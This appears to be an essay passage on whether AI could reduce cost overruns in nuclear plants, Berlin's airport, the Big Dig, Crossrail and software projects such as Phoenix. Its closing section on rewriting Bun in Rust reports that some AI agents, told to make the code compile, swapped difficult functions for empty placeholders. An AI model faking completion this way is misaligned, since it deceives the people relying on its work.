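The plants begun in 1966–67 cost twice their estimates, but they took an average of 91 months to build, so they typically opened around 1974 or 1975. In March 1968, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was already reporting that nuclear plant costs had risen 15 to 20 percent in a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*. Some of that increase came from higher prices for labour and materials, which also affected coal and oil plants.

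Safety rules were also multiplying well before the accident. AEI cites a count by Charles Komanoff, an American energy analyst, in which the number of official guides to acceptable nuclear design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. This is a crude measure of regulation, since one guide may cover a minor test and another a whole cooling system.

### What Komanoff's statistics showed

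Komanoff collected the costs of completed plants and used regression to estimate how cost varied with one factor while holding others fixed. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* gives his results for plants with construction permits from 1967–71. Plants with permits from about 1967 cost $400 to $500 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, excluding interest. Those with permits from 1970–71 cost $900 to $1,300, even though most of them opened before the accident.

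Komanoff also compared nuclear plants with coal plants, which helps rule out causes common to all construction. In 1971, new nuclear plants cost about 5 percent more to build than new coal plants. By 1978, they cost 50 percent more, even though coal plants had added expensive pollution controls. He predicted that nuclear plants finished in the mid to late 1980s would cost 1.75 to 2.65 times as much as coal plants. In 1985, he reported that the average ratio for 1980s plants was between 2.0 and 2.5.

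That was a good forecast, but it doesn't show that rules were the only cause. Komanoff blamed both new safety requirements and managers who failed to adapt to them. In his later analysis of plants due to open in the 1980s, each site a utility had already built lowered the estimated cost of its next plant by 8 to 10 percent.

The Energy Information Administration found in its own regressions that a 1 percent longer construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost. Its researchers warned that slow construction might not be the cause of the higher cost. New rules, redesign, idle workers and low morale could all make a plant slower to build and more expensive, and the researchers couldn't use the data to separate the effects of regulation from those of management.

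Measuring regulation's effect on costs was difficult because the number of rules and the industry's experience both grew almost steadily over time. Soldatos, an economist at Clark University, objected that Komanoff's regressions and similar ones ignored how much the technical and regulatory environment changed from year to year. A smooth trend can't show whether costs jumped when a particular rule was introduced.

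Komanoff told an anti-nuclear rally in 1979 that nuclear power was finished in the United States, but he now supports building more of it. In *Nuclear Power*, Komanoff (2026) describes a new paper he wrote with James Boucher, which forecasts that future American reactors will have an average overnight cost of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, half the cost of Vogtle. They blame Vogtle's cost on Georgia Power's management and put the chance of another reactor costing as much at less than 2 percent. That estimate seems overconfident, since the only other large reactors begun in the United States this century were the two abandoned at V.C. Summer.

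### Where the extra money went

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used five decades of American data to look for the causes more directly. They first fitted a learning curve to the overnight costs of 107 plants and found a learning rate of −115 percent, meaning the cost per kilowatt more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity.

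An average across all reactors might hide progress within individual designs, but costs rose for each of the four most-used standard designs as builders completed more plants. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants that shared a reactor design still differed in other ways, so this result doesn't rule out savings from building identical plants.

A Westinghouse plant became much more expensive between 1976 and 1987, although the reactor design stayed the same. In a breakdown of the plant's cost into 61 items, indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase. These are costs such as engineering, supervision, inspection and temporary buildings, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go into the structure.

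In 1988, the government database behind these figures listed several reasons for the higher costs. Safety rules had multiplied, and companies struggled to respond to them. Designers kept changing the plans, and construction followed too soon after engineering. Managers were preoccupied with inspections, and workers lost morale as they redid their work. Several of these problems started with regulation, but poor planning could make them worse.

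Finally, the researchers built a bottom-up model of the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor. It calculates the cost of each part from the quantity of material, its price and the labour needed to install it. The labour part works like this:

labour cost per cubic metre = hourly wage ÷ cubic metres installed per hour

Between 1976 and 1987, the building's design didn't change, but output per hour fell by about 50 percent for concrete and 40 percent for steel. At constant wages, those falls would double the labour cost per cubic metre for concrete and raise it by two thirds for steel.

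Most of the increase up to 2017 came from the AP1000's new design. In an emergency, air flows naturally between its steel shell and outer concrete building, which reduces the need for operators to intervene. But the two layers no longer support each other, so each has to be stronger. The steel shell became five times as thick as in 1987, which was the largest single contribution to the increase.

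Productivity remained poor at Vogtle and V.C. Summer, where crews installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry cost guidelines assumed, and steel 3 to 4 times more slowly. According to interviews from the earlier construction period, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

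Eash-Gates and colleagues linked about a third of the rise in direct containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety supervision and other requirements that interfered with work on site. That share is uncertain, and the full effect of safety could be larger because designers also had safety in mind when they changed the AP1000's containment. The researchers attributed about 70 percent of the increase to all on-site problems combined, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the new design caused most of it. The containment building accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so the findings may not apply to the pipes and cables elsewhere in the plant.

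### Was regulation the main cause?

The 2016 study by Lovering and colleagues compared nuclear costs in seven countries to find out whether rising costs were inevitable. If they were, we'd expect costs to rise in much the same way everywhere. *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, took the study to show that they weren't inevitable, and blamed most of the American increase on regulation after Three Mile Island.

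France provides mixed evidence. It built 58 reactors between the early 1970s and late 1990s. Komanoff found that building many identical ones at once saved money, but that real costs per kilowatt still rose by 3 to 4 percent a year, a rate that doubles costs in roughly 20 years. American costs rose by about 14 percent a year in the 1970s and early 1980s, which doubles them in a little over five. So costs can rise under a different regulator, but something made them rise much faster in the United States.

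South Korea, China and Japan have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990. But Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified costs for these countries are mostly missing. Even if South Korean reactors are as cheap as their builders claim, comparing them with reactors elsewhere can't separate the effect of regulation from the effect of experienced crews and suppliers.

Costs also varied widely among American plants under the same national regulator. In the early 1980s, the expected cost per kilowatt of the Shoreham plant on Long Island was more than four times that of the McGuire plant in North Carolina. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities managing their own construction had overnight costs about 35 percent lower than those that hired outside managers. Federal rules alone can't explain these differences, although the same rule change may raise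 costs less at a well-managed plant.

Local opposition may explain some of the variation in nuclear costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found higher construction costs for nuclear plants, but not coal plants, in places with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies. The author called the evidence suggestive and wanted larger samples and direct measures of opposition. Cohen (1979) found that objectors in licensing cases had a major effect on costs and delays but could not force major design changes.

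Regulation probably caused a large part of the increase in American nuclear costs, often by making weak management more expensive. A competent team could reduce the damage from a new rule by quickly finding every affected drawing and keeping crews busy elsewhere, but it still had to pay for the extra equipment and couldn't prevent the next rule.

### What could AI take over?

Abundant AI planning could do much of the engineering created by tightening rules during construction. In government cost estimates, engineering and field supervision grew from 1.3 hours per kilowatt in 1967 to 9.2 in 1980. At the 1980 rate, a 1,000-megawatt plant needed more than 9 million hours. AI could rerun earthquake calculations, redraw supports, write licence amendments and check inspection records against the rules. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that they would use AI to help draft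 the engineering and safety reports for licence applications.

At our half-built plant, this could shorten the first two steps from months to days. AI might also identify which walls to leave untouched until the new drawings are ready. Crews would still have to drill the concrete and install the snubbers, and inspectors would still have to check them.

AI could also help regulators decide which changes are worth making. GAO found that NRC staff had pressed for changes without a detailed analysis of costs and benefits, and that utilities felt they had to make them to win approval. Some of these changes did nothing for safety. An article in Regulation (1987), a policy magazine, warned that repairing welds because of tiny voids could weaken the steel. In October 1985, the NRC revised its rules on imposing changes, but AI could still make the necessary analysis much cheaper, and perhaps reveal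 a weakness before construction rather than halfway through.

Analysis can't determine how much risk people should accept. If a $50 million change would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, someone with authority still has to decide whether to require it. Residents may want a public hearing even if they agree with the calculation. Hearings and reviews might not become much shorter, because objectors could use AI to prepare more challenges and regulators could demand more analysis once it became easier to produce.

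### Changing the rules before construction

American governments have tried to settle more questions before construction starts. Since 1989, designers have been able to get a reactor design certified once, and later applicants can refer to it instead of starting again. In *The Design Certification Deep Freeze*, a fierce attack on the NRC, Devanney reports that the agency extended the life of a certificate from 15 to 40 years in September 2025. The NRC expected this to save $55 million over 65 years, less than 1 percent of the cost of Vogtle's two new reactors.

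Renewing the AP1000's design certification could save more. In April 2026, Westinghouse asked the NRC to make Vogtle Unit 4, as built, the standard for future American AP1000s, according to POWER magazine's *Westinghouse Files to Update AP1000 Design Certification*. A designer can normally renew a certification only in the three years before it expires. The NRC exempted Westinghouse from that rule in July, as World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026) reported, and approved the renewal in October.

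The renewed certificate for the AP1000 reactor design lasts until 2066. Future applicants can use design changes that the NRC approved at Vogtle without seeking approval again, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066*. They still need approval for environmental, safety and security matters at each site. The savings are only a forecast until somebody builds another plant, and Vogtle's builders needed repeated licence amendments even though the design was certified.

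The NRC is also carrying out reforms under several executive orders and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to make licensing more efficient. One of the orders, from May 2025, required the agency to set an 18-month deadline for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors. AI might help the staff finish their analysis within that time, but the deadline came from the president. A future president could remove it, and another serious accident could lead the NRC to change the rules again for plants already under construction.

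## Which overruns came mainly from poor design and coordination?

Late changes are expensive. Regulators imposed many of the changes to American reactors, but owners can cause similar trouble by building one part of a project before anyone has designed the part that has to fit inside it. Megaprojects are prone to this because owners divide them into packages, each with its own designers and contractor, and there may be nobody checking whether the packages fit together.

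Berlin Brandenburg Airport, Boston's Big Dig and London's Crossrail railway all had such gaps, and they are some of the best evidence that more careful thought would have helped. But all three also had faults that people knew about and didn't try to fix.

### How software finds a clash

Designers can find many clashes between pipes, ducts and cable trays before construction by combining their work in a 3D model and running clash-detection software on it.

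A simple version treats each part as a box. Two parts clash if their boxes overlap in length, width and height at once. Suppose a ventilation duct occupies the space from 3.0 to 3.5 metres above the floor, and a cable tray crosses its path. The two clash if the bottom of the tray is at 3.4 metres, but not if a designer raises it to 3.6 metres. A model with 10,000 parts contains about 50 million pairs, which a computer can check easily but a person could not.

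The software can also check clearances, such as the space a fitter needs to reach a valve. If the designers link the model to the schedule, the software can flag when a scaffold and a crane need the same space in the same week.

The savings from this are hard to estimate. If the software finds 1,000 clashes and a contractor assumes each would have cost $5,000 to fix on site, the claimed saving is $5 million. But one badly placed duct might account for fifty of those clashes, and a fitter might have solved others by bending a pipe. Comparing similar projects built with and without the software would give better evidence, although firms that use it may also be better organised. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought the results of digital building models were generally disappointing.

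One reason might be that the software can compare only what is in the model. It can't find a clash with equipment that nobody has designed yet, or with a pipe that a crew installed in the wrong place.

### Berlin Brandenburg Airport

Berlin's new airport was due to open in June 2012. Weeks beforehand, the airport company cancelled the opening and dismissed its technical director and the general planner responsible for the overall design. *Tätigkeitsbericht des Sonderausschusses BER*, a speech by the Greens in Brandenburg's state parliament, describes the cancellation as a complete surprise. The airport finally opened on 31 October 2020, about nine years after the date first planned. In March 2018, its supervisory board put the total cost at €7.3 billion, more than three and a half times the original estimate, according to Corporate Travel Community's *Was ist denn hier los*.

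Much of the trouble involved the terminal's smoke-extraction system, which removes smoke during a fire and lets in fresh air so that people can escape. Engineers use a matrix to specify how such a system should behave, with a row for each area of the building and a column for each fan and flap. One row might specify that if detectors find smoke in the check-in hall, fans 2 and 3 start, flap 7 opens and flap 8 stays shut. If the owners add a wall across the hall, that row becomes two, and someone has to recalculate the airflow, move cables and rewrite the control software. The owners in Berlin did change the terminal while crews were building it.

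The project also had no general contractor to take responsibility for the whole building, so the airport company had to coordinate many separate firms. Even the smoke-extraction controls were ordered in stages. Siemens was responsible for controlling the parts that remove smoke, but the airport company announced that it had added the fresh-air controls to Siemens's order only in October 2013 (Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg, 2014). Fans can't clear smoke properly unless fresh air replaces it. Siemens also had to wait for other firms to finish their work and for the final matrix.

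The matrix took years. In 2016, the Berlin government told the city's parliament that planners had completed it but were still revising it to include additions from contractors and lessons from the first trial runs. A later report on the project listed 863 technical deficiencies.

A planner with all the drawings could probably have prevented a lot of this. AI could check that every fan has a cable and that no two rows of the matrix contradict each other. Clash detection would miss errors like a fan starting at the wrong moment, because it only checks whether components overlap in space. But no planner could have known the results of the trial runs in advance. Imtech, one of the contractors, also became insolvent, and the government said in 2015 that it couldn't yet assess the effects (*Was passiert am BER Pier Süd*, Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin).

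Some of the airport's extra cost was for its neighbours' noise insulation, which had nothing to do with drawings. In Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg's *Prüfung der Betätigung des Landes Brandenburg als Gesellschafter* (2015), the state auditors provisionally found that, by November 2008 at the latest, the company should have allowed for hundreds of millions of euros in extra costs. A finance minister raised the matter in committee but lost the vote. Two of the four members present opposed him, and they had pointed out that if the business plan included the costs, the company might have to set money aside for them. Better analysis wouldn't have helped, since the members understood the consequences of the figures well enough.

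### How much of the Big Dig's cost came from bad design?

The Big Dig replaced an elevated motorway through central Boston with tunnels, and extended another motorway under the harbour to the airport. Its planners first expected to finish in 1998 for $2.6 billion. By 2003, they expected to finish in 2005 for $14.6 billion, according to the National Academies' *Completing the "Big Dig"* (2003), an expert review. Insurance Journal (2007) reported a total of $14.798 billion.

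These figures suggest that the cost grew almost sixfold, but the original estimate was in 1982 dollars. The table below shows how the project's managers explained the $12 billion increase up to 2003. I calculated the last row by subtracting their figures from the total.

| Reason for the increase | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | $6.5 billion | 54% |
| Added scope and measures to limit disruption | $3.4 billion | 28% |
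| Efforts to keep to the schedule | $0.4 billion | 3% |
| Everything else | $1.8 billion | 15% |

Adjusted for inflation, the cost roughly tripled. Design errors and poor coordination presumably belong mostly in the last row, which also has to cover problems such as unforeseen ground conditions, so they may have directly caused less than 15 percent of the increase. But the managers had a reason to blame inflation. Poor coordination also added to the inflation share indirectly, because delays pushed spending into years with higher prices.

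The measures to limit disruption, such as bypass roads, were at least partly predictable. The project's 1985 environmental statement identified a need for them but didn't include their cost. The Massachusetts inspector general later reported that in 1994 the management consultants gave state officials an estimate of almost $14 billion. A lack of analysis doesn't explain why the official figure stayed lower after that.

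### Building before the other packages were ready

To save time, the Big Dig's managers started building the first packages before designers had finished the later ones, a practice called fast-tracking. The designs for the civil works were complete, but designers often had to change them to make room for systems that other teams designed later. This led to a high rate of changes and claims.

Other problems came from a similar lack of coordination. To save money, the managers lined parts of the tunnels with stainless steel panels, which apparently interfered with the wireless communications. The motorway extension to the airport opened in January 2003 instead of September 2002, mainly because of a single contract for traffic monitors and controls. A planner who could see every work package might have anticipated both problems.

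The managers claimed that fast-tracking saved three dollars for every dollar it cost. The National Academies committee doubted this because it didn't think the managers had counted the full cost of the changes and delays.

AI could largely remove the trade-off between starting construction early and finishing the design first. Suppose a project needs three years of design and then five of construction, or eight years in total. Starting construction after one year of design cuts the total to six years, or seven if changed drawings cause a year of rework. If AI finished the design in three months, crews could wait for complete drawings and still finish in five and a quarter years.

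I think this is this section's strongest reason to expect AI to speed up construction. But it depends on owners deciding as quickly as AI can produce drawings. The Big Dig's owners couldn't, and their slow decision on how to cross the Charles River delayed that part of the project by years.

The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General also found cases where managers had ignored good advice. Its report *A Big Dig Cost Recovery Referral* (2003) covers 13 contracts that the office had reviewed before construction. About 1,600 changes raised their combined cost from $310 million to $435 million. On one contract, the office had recommended that the contractor not start until the site was accessible. The managers replied that they had the problem under control, but access problems and revised milestones later added $4.7 million.

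The office linked $24.8 million of the increases it found to its own earlier warnings, but not all of that is evidence of bad planning. About $6 million went on renovating the project's headquarters, and $4.6 million came from moving work from one contract to another, which raises the cost of one contract but may raise the total by much less. The office also had a reason to show that its advice had been good. Still, some mistakes were clearly avoidable. Builders had to make one change, costing almost $10,000, to satisfy the state's lift inspectors, although the designers could have looked up the requirements in the building code.

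### The ceiling collapse

In July 2006, about 26 tons of concrete and metal fell from the ceiling of a Big Dig tunnel onto a car and killed a passenger. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Ceiling Collapse in the Interstate 90 Connector Tunnel* (2007) explains the cause.

The ceiling hung from steel rods that workers had glued with epoxy into holes in the tunnel roof. Some epoxies creep, meaning they stretch slowly under a constant load. Before the panels were hung, testers were supposed to pull on each rod for two minutes with 125 percent of its intended load. An epoxy that creeps over weeks or years can easily pass this test.

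The builders had a warning in 1999, when a worker noticed that some supports had begun to slip in a section of ceiling hung about a month earlier. By October, one support had moved more than half an inch. It had passed its original test in July, but when testers pulled on it again, it held for a few seconds and then came out with almost no resistance.

The companies looked for and found installation errors, such as dirty holes and overtightened nuts. The epoxy's supplier told them that problems with glued anchors usually show up immediately rather than over time. According to the investigators, the supplier knew that this type of epoxy performed poorly under long-term loads. The builders replaced the anchors that had slipped, but nobody monitored the rest afterward.

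A planner who knew about creep could have chosen a different epoxy or type of anchor before anyone drilled a hole. Clash detection would not have helped here, because every part was in the right place. The investigators blamed the construction industry's general lack of understanding of creep and the supplier's incomplete information. AI could help a lot with the lack of understanding by bringing specialist knowledge to designers who didn't know they needed it. After the anchors slipped in 1999, even a well-informed planner would have had to hang weights from some of them for weeks to be sure of the cause.

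### Crossrail

Crossrail's designers shared digital models, so it offers a test of whether better design tools are enough. In 2010, the British government and London's transport authority agreed £14.8 billion of funding for the railway and planned to open its central section under London in December 2018. That section opened in May 2022. By mid-2021, the forecast cost was £18.9 billion, excluding trains, according to the National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021).

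An earlier audit, the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019), traces much of the trouble to how the project was organised. Crossrail Ltd, the public company in charge, divided the main works into 36 contracts. It gave the tunnel builders detailed designs but gave the contractors for track, signals and other systems only a high-level concept and asked them to design the rest. The auditors noted that this created a risk of conflicting designs. At Paddington station, difficulty coordinating with the systems contractors led to many design changes, which delayed the mechanical and electrical work.

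The contracts made these gaps expensive. If a station builder handed over a site late, the track contractor could claim compensation from Crossrail Ltd. Contractors had filed 21,000 notices of such events by January 2016. The table below shows the cost of contract changes between 2013 and 2018. The last column is my rough judgement.

| Reason for the change | Cost | Could better planning have prevented it? |
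|---|---|---|
| Settling contractors' claims | £936 million | Partly |
| Design changes | £714 million | Mostly |
| Reordering or speeding up work | £326 million | Partly |
| New scope | £198 million | Hardly |
| Other, including unexpected site conditions | £337 million | Hardly |

If better planning had prevented all the design changes and half the claims, it would have saved about £1.2 billion, nearly half of the £2.5 billion total. That is probably an overestimate, since some design changes would have happened anyway.

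A digital model can show that a cable tray fits in a station, but not whether the station will be ready when the electricians arrive. Crossrail Ltd didn't have a schedule that showed this either. From 2015, it managed the work with an aspirational plan that was meant to make suppliers work faster but didn't adequately show how the contracts depended on one another. By March 2016, the contractor installing track and other tunnel systems had completed 28 percent of its work instead of the planned 49 percent. Crossrail Ltd revised the plan, and the contractor fell behind again. The company didn't start producing a detailed, realistic plan until late 2018.

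AI could have produced such a plan much earlier, but it's less clear that anyone would have used it. As at Vogtle, managers stuck to an opening date that their own data contradicted. Several people told the auditors that Crossrail's executives saw the difficulties but believed an exceptional team could overcome them. The government and the transport authority had given the company so much autonomy that they had few contractual ways to intervene.

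Trying to meet the deadline also wasted time. A failed transformer connection had delayed train tests in the tunnels by three months, so in early 2018 the company alternated between testing trains and letting crews work. But the train and signalling software wasn't ready, so the company learned little from the tests, which kept crews off the site. Someone who compared the state of the software with what the tests were meant to check could have predicted this.

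Crossrail Ltd's later forecasts suggest that the true state of the project was also hard to know. In April 2019, with new managers and a more detailed plan, the company expected to open the central section between October 2020 and March 2021. It missed even the later date by more than a year. The pandemic was partly responsible, but the National Audit Office also found that the railway had been further from completion and more complicated than the company or its sponsors understood. AI could have read every contractor's records for signs of this, but people would still have had to inspect the stations to check that the records matched what crews had built.

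## Why do software projects, which are almost pure thought, overrun so badly?

Part of Crossrail's delay came from train and signalling software that wasn't ready for testing. Software needs no foundations, forgings or cranes, and a programmer can copy finished code for almost nothing. If software projects overrun as badly as power stations, a large overrun doesn't by itself show that a project hit a physical limit.

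The comparison is imperfect because information technology (IT) projects can also involve buying computers, transferring old records and retraining staff. But most of the work is deciding what a system should do, writing the code and checking it.

### How bad are IT overruns?

In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) compared budgets with results for 1,471 IT projects, which cost $167 million on average. The mean cost overrun was 27 percent, almost the same as for the 258 transport projects in Flyvbjerg's first database. But one in six projects had an average cost overrun of 200 percent and a schedule overrun of almost 70 percent. Those projects alone add about 33 percentage points to the mean cost overrun, so the rest must have come in slightly under budget on average.

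*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reports a higher mean overrun from a larger sample of 4,677 projects. On average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, but the median project matched its estimate exactly, and underruns were about as common as overruns.

The researchers fitted a Pareto curve to the projects that cost more than twice their estimates. In the form used earlier, α was about 1.3, so about 12 percent of these projects would cost more than ten times their estimates. (The researchers report 2.3 because they write the curve with an exponent that is larger by one.) The tail was even fatter further out. When they started the curve at points between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, α fell below 1, which fits the later finding that IT overruns have no finite mean.

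Some of these extreme ratios come from tiny budgets. The worst came from a small software customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one job adds about 6 percentage points to the sample's mean overrun, although a large company could easily absorb the loss.

Nuclear power and the Olympic Games have higher mean overruns than IT, and a larger share of their projects go badly wrong. But the 18 percent of IT projects in the tail of Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data overran by 447 percent on average, more than twice as much as the nuclear and Olympic projects in the tail. The typical project in *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT, met its budget but took 24 percent longer than expected.

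These samples probably make IT projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to share data, and firms that keep good records may also run projects well. The researchers also left out abandoned projects.

Software's reputation is worse than these figures suggest, partly because of surveys by the Standish Group, an American consultancy. Its 1994 *CHAOS* report gave an average cost overrun of 189 percent and classed only 16 percent of projects as successful. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold, two Norwegian software researchers, objected in 2006 that other surveys from the period found average overruns of about a third. They also noted that Standish had asked managers for stories of failure. Three smaller studies reviewed in the 2022 paper found average overruns of 10, 25 and 28 percent, which supports the critics.

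The Dutch computer scientists Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef criticized the Standish surveys for a different reason in 2010. Standish judged success mainly by whether a project stayed within its original estimates, so managers could improve their results by padding those estimates. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone builds software.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. If each of n people has to communicate with all the others, the number of links between them is:

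links = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A team of 5 has 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 links between pairs of members, while a team of 50 has 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225. If maintaining a link takes each of the two people 15 minutes a week, each member spends one hour a week on this in the small team and more than 12 in the large one.

Managers can avoid most of this by dividing the work. If ten teams of five each have one representative who talks to the other nine, there are 100 links within teams and 45 between them. But the division works only if the parts of the program are nearly independent, and somebody has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. Crossrail, which was divided into 36 contracts, had the same difficulty.

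Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the fat tail may also arise because a problem in one part of a program can set off problems in others that depend on it. For example, changing how a payroll system stores dates might break its pension calculations, and the repair might break its tax forms. The researchers produced extreme overruns this way in a computer simulation, which makes the explanation plausible, but confirming it would require records of how problems spread through real projects.

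AI agents could read every change to a program in seconds, which should make communication much faster. They could still make incompatible changes at the same time.

### Canada's Phoenix payroll system

In 2009, the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The new system, Phoenix, started running in February 2016. The account below draws mainly on the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

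The government approved C$155 million to build and introduce the software. In 2012, after the planning phase, its contractor IBM estimated that this would cost C$274 million, or 77 percent more. The executives in charge didn't ask for more money, but worked with IBM to fit the project to the budget by removing or postponing more than 100 important functions. One was processing retroactive pay, which people receive, for example, after filling in for their boss.

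The executives also saved time and money on testing. They planned a trial with one department, but cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch. Nobody tested the system as a whole. The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions due at launch and found 30 missing. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested those.

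Meanwhile, the government was replacing about 1,200 jobs for pay advisers, who processed pay and corrected errors, with 550 jobs at a new pay centre in New Brunswick. It expected the whole reform to save about C$70 million a year. In April 2017, about half of employees had an error in their pay. By June, the errors totalled more than C$520 million in pay that employees were owed or had to repay.

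At launch, Phoenix may not have looked like a cost overrun, because the executives had cut the system to fit the budget. Most of the financial damage came later. The government projected C$540 million for repairs, and the Auditor General warned that this wouldn't be enough, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Cost to fix Phoenix pay system to surpass $540 million*. A database that compared the approved budget with spending at launch would have missed the repair costs.

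Buying standard software didn't prevent the trouble with Phoenix, which was a customised version of PeopleSoft, a commercial product. *Overspend?* found that standard software projects were the most likely to run far over budget, although people thought them easy to introduce. A standard program is modular in the sense that thousands of organisations use the same code, but each organisation has its own pay rules.

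AI might have made programming cheap enough to build all the functions for C$155 million, which would have removed the main reason for cutting them. It could also have read the pay rules of all 101 departments and agencies and listed the cases that Phoenix didn't handle. But part of the problem was that nobody had collected the requirements, because the department in charge hadn't fully consulted the others about what they needed. Some of those requirements were probably known only to pay advisers and not written down.

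The decision to launch Phoenix is harder to blame on a lack of analysis, because the executives knew about many of the critical weaknesses. The deputy minister, the department's top civil servant, received no independent information that Phoenix wasn't ready, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’*. AI could have written an independent assessment from the test records, but someone outside the project with the power to stop the launch would have had to ask for it.

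### What happened when AI wrote the code?

Programmers have used AI more heavily than people in most other professions, so we can look at what happens to a software project when one kind of thinking suddenly becomes abundant.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and merge into the main program. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

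AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers who adopted AI with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The typical pull request became larger, which suggests that developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers think the result is closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, because the company didn't cap spending on AI tools and had plenty of new code to work on. In repositories started before 2022, the gain was only about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

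The extra code then had to pass review. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but this measure would miss defects that take years to matter.

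Other organisations may not be following the same path. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects, where humans consistently reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests written without AI. The rate for those written with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

A software company can relax its own approval rules, but the owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant would have needed the regulator's agreement to let an AI sign off on their electrical inspections.

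### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the effect of AI through to published software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table below gives its estimates for developers who adopted every available kind of AI tool, including agents that work unsupervised.

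| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Developers saved 180 percent more changes but published only 30 percent more releases. More new apps also appeared on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't increase.

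The researchers explain the shrinking gains with weak links. If people still have to review the code, decide what to build and prepare each release, those steps limit how much extra code helps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. Here is a simplified, one-stage version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration:

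output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to only 1.26. The pump on our pump house's critical path similarly limited the gains from faster design, which couldn't shorten the wait for delivery.

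Other explanations could account for part of the gap. AI may write longer code to do the same thing, and developers may be starting small projects they never intend to publish. The study also leaves out most internal company software. Quartz (2026) points out that some of the new code may not have shipped yet, because unsupervised agents became widely available only in mid-2025. If so, releases should catch up over the next few years.

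### Half a million lines in 11 days

One project went much faster than these averages suggest. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once on the 535,496 lines of code, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. The AI work would have cost around $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have taken about a year to do the translation by hand.

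Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But some of his account is easy to check. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed that Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on many people's computers, already contained the new version of Bun.

The project ran into a coordination problem like those behind Brooks's law. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents started running commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. Later, when he told them to get the program to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He fixed this by changing the instructions for the agents that reviewed the code.

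The old program already defined the right answer, so the job was unusually easy to check and nobody had to ask what users wanted. Bun also had tests that made more than a million checks on some systems, and they worked equally well on the new version because they were written in a third language. An agent could change the code, run a test and see whether the change had helped. Sumner could also approve the result himself, and he did so before he was confident enough to publish it as a finished release.

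Even these tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut how many long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. By 19 July, two months after Sumner merged the new code, Bun's developers had still published it only as a preview.

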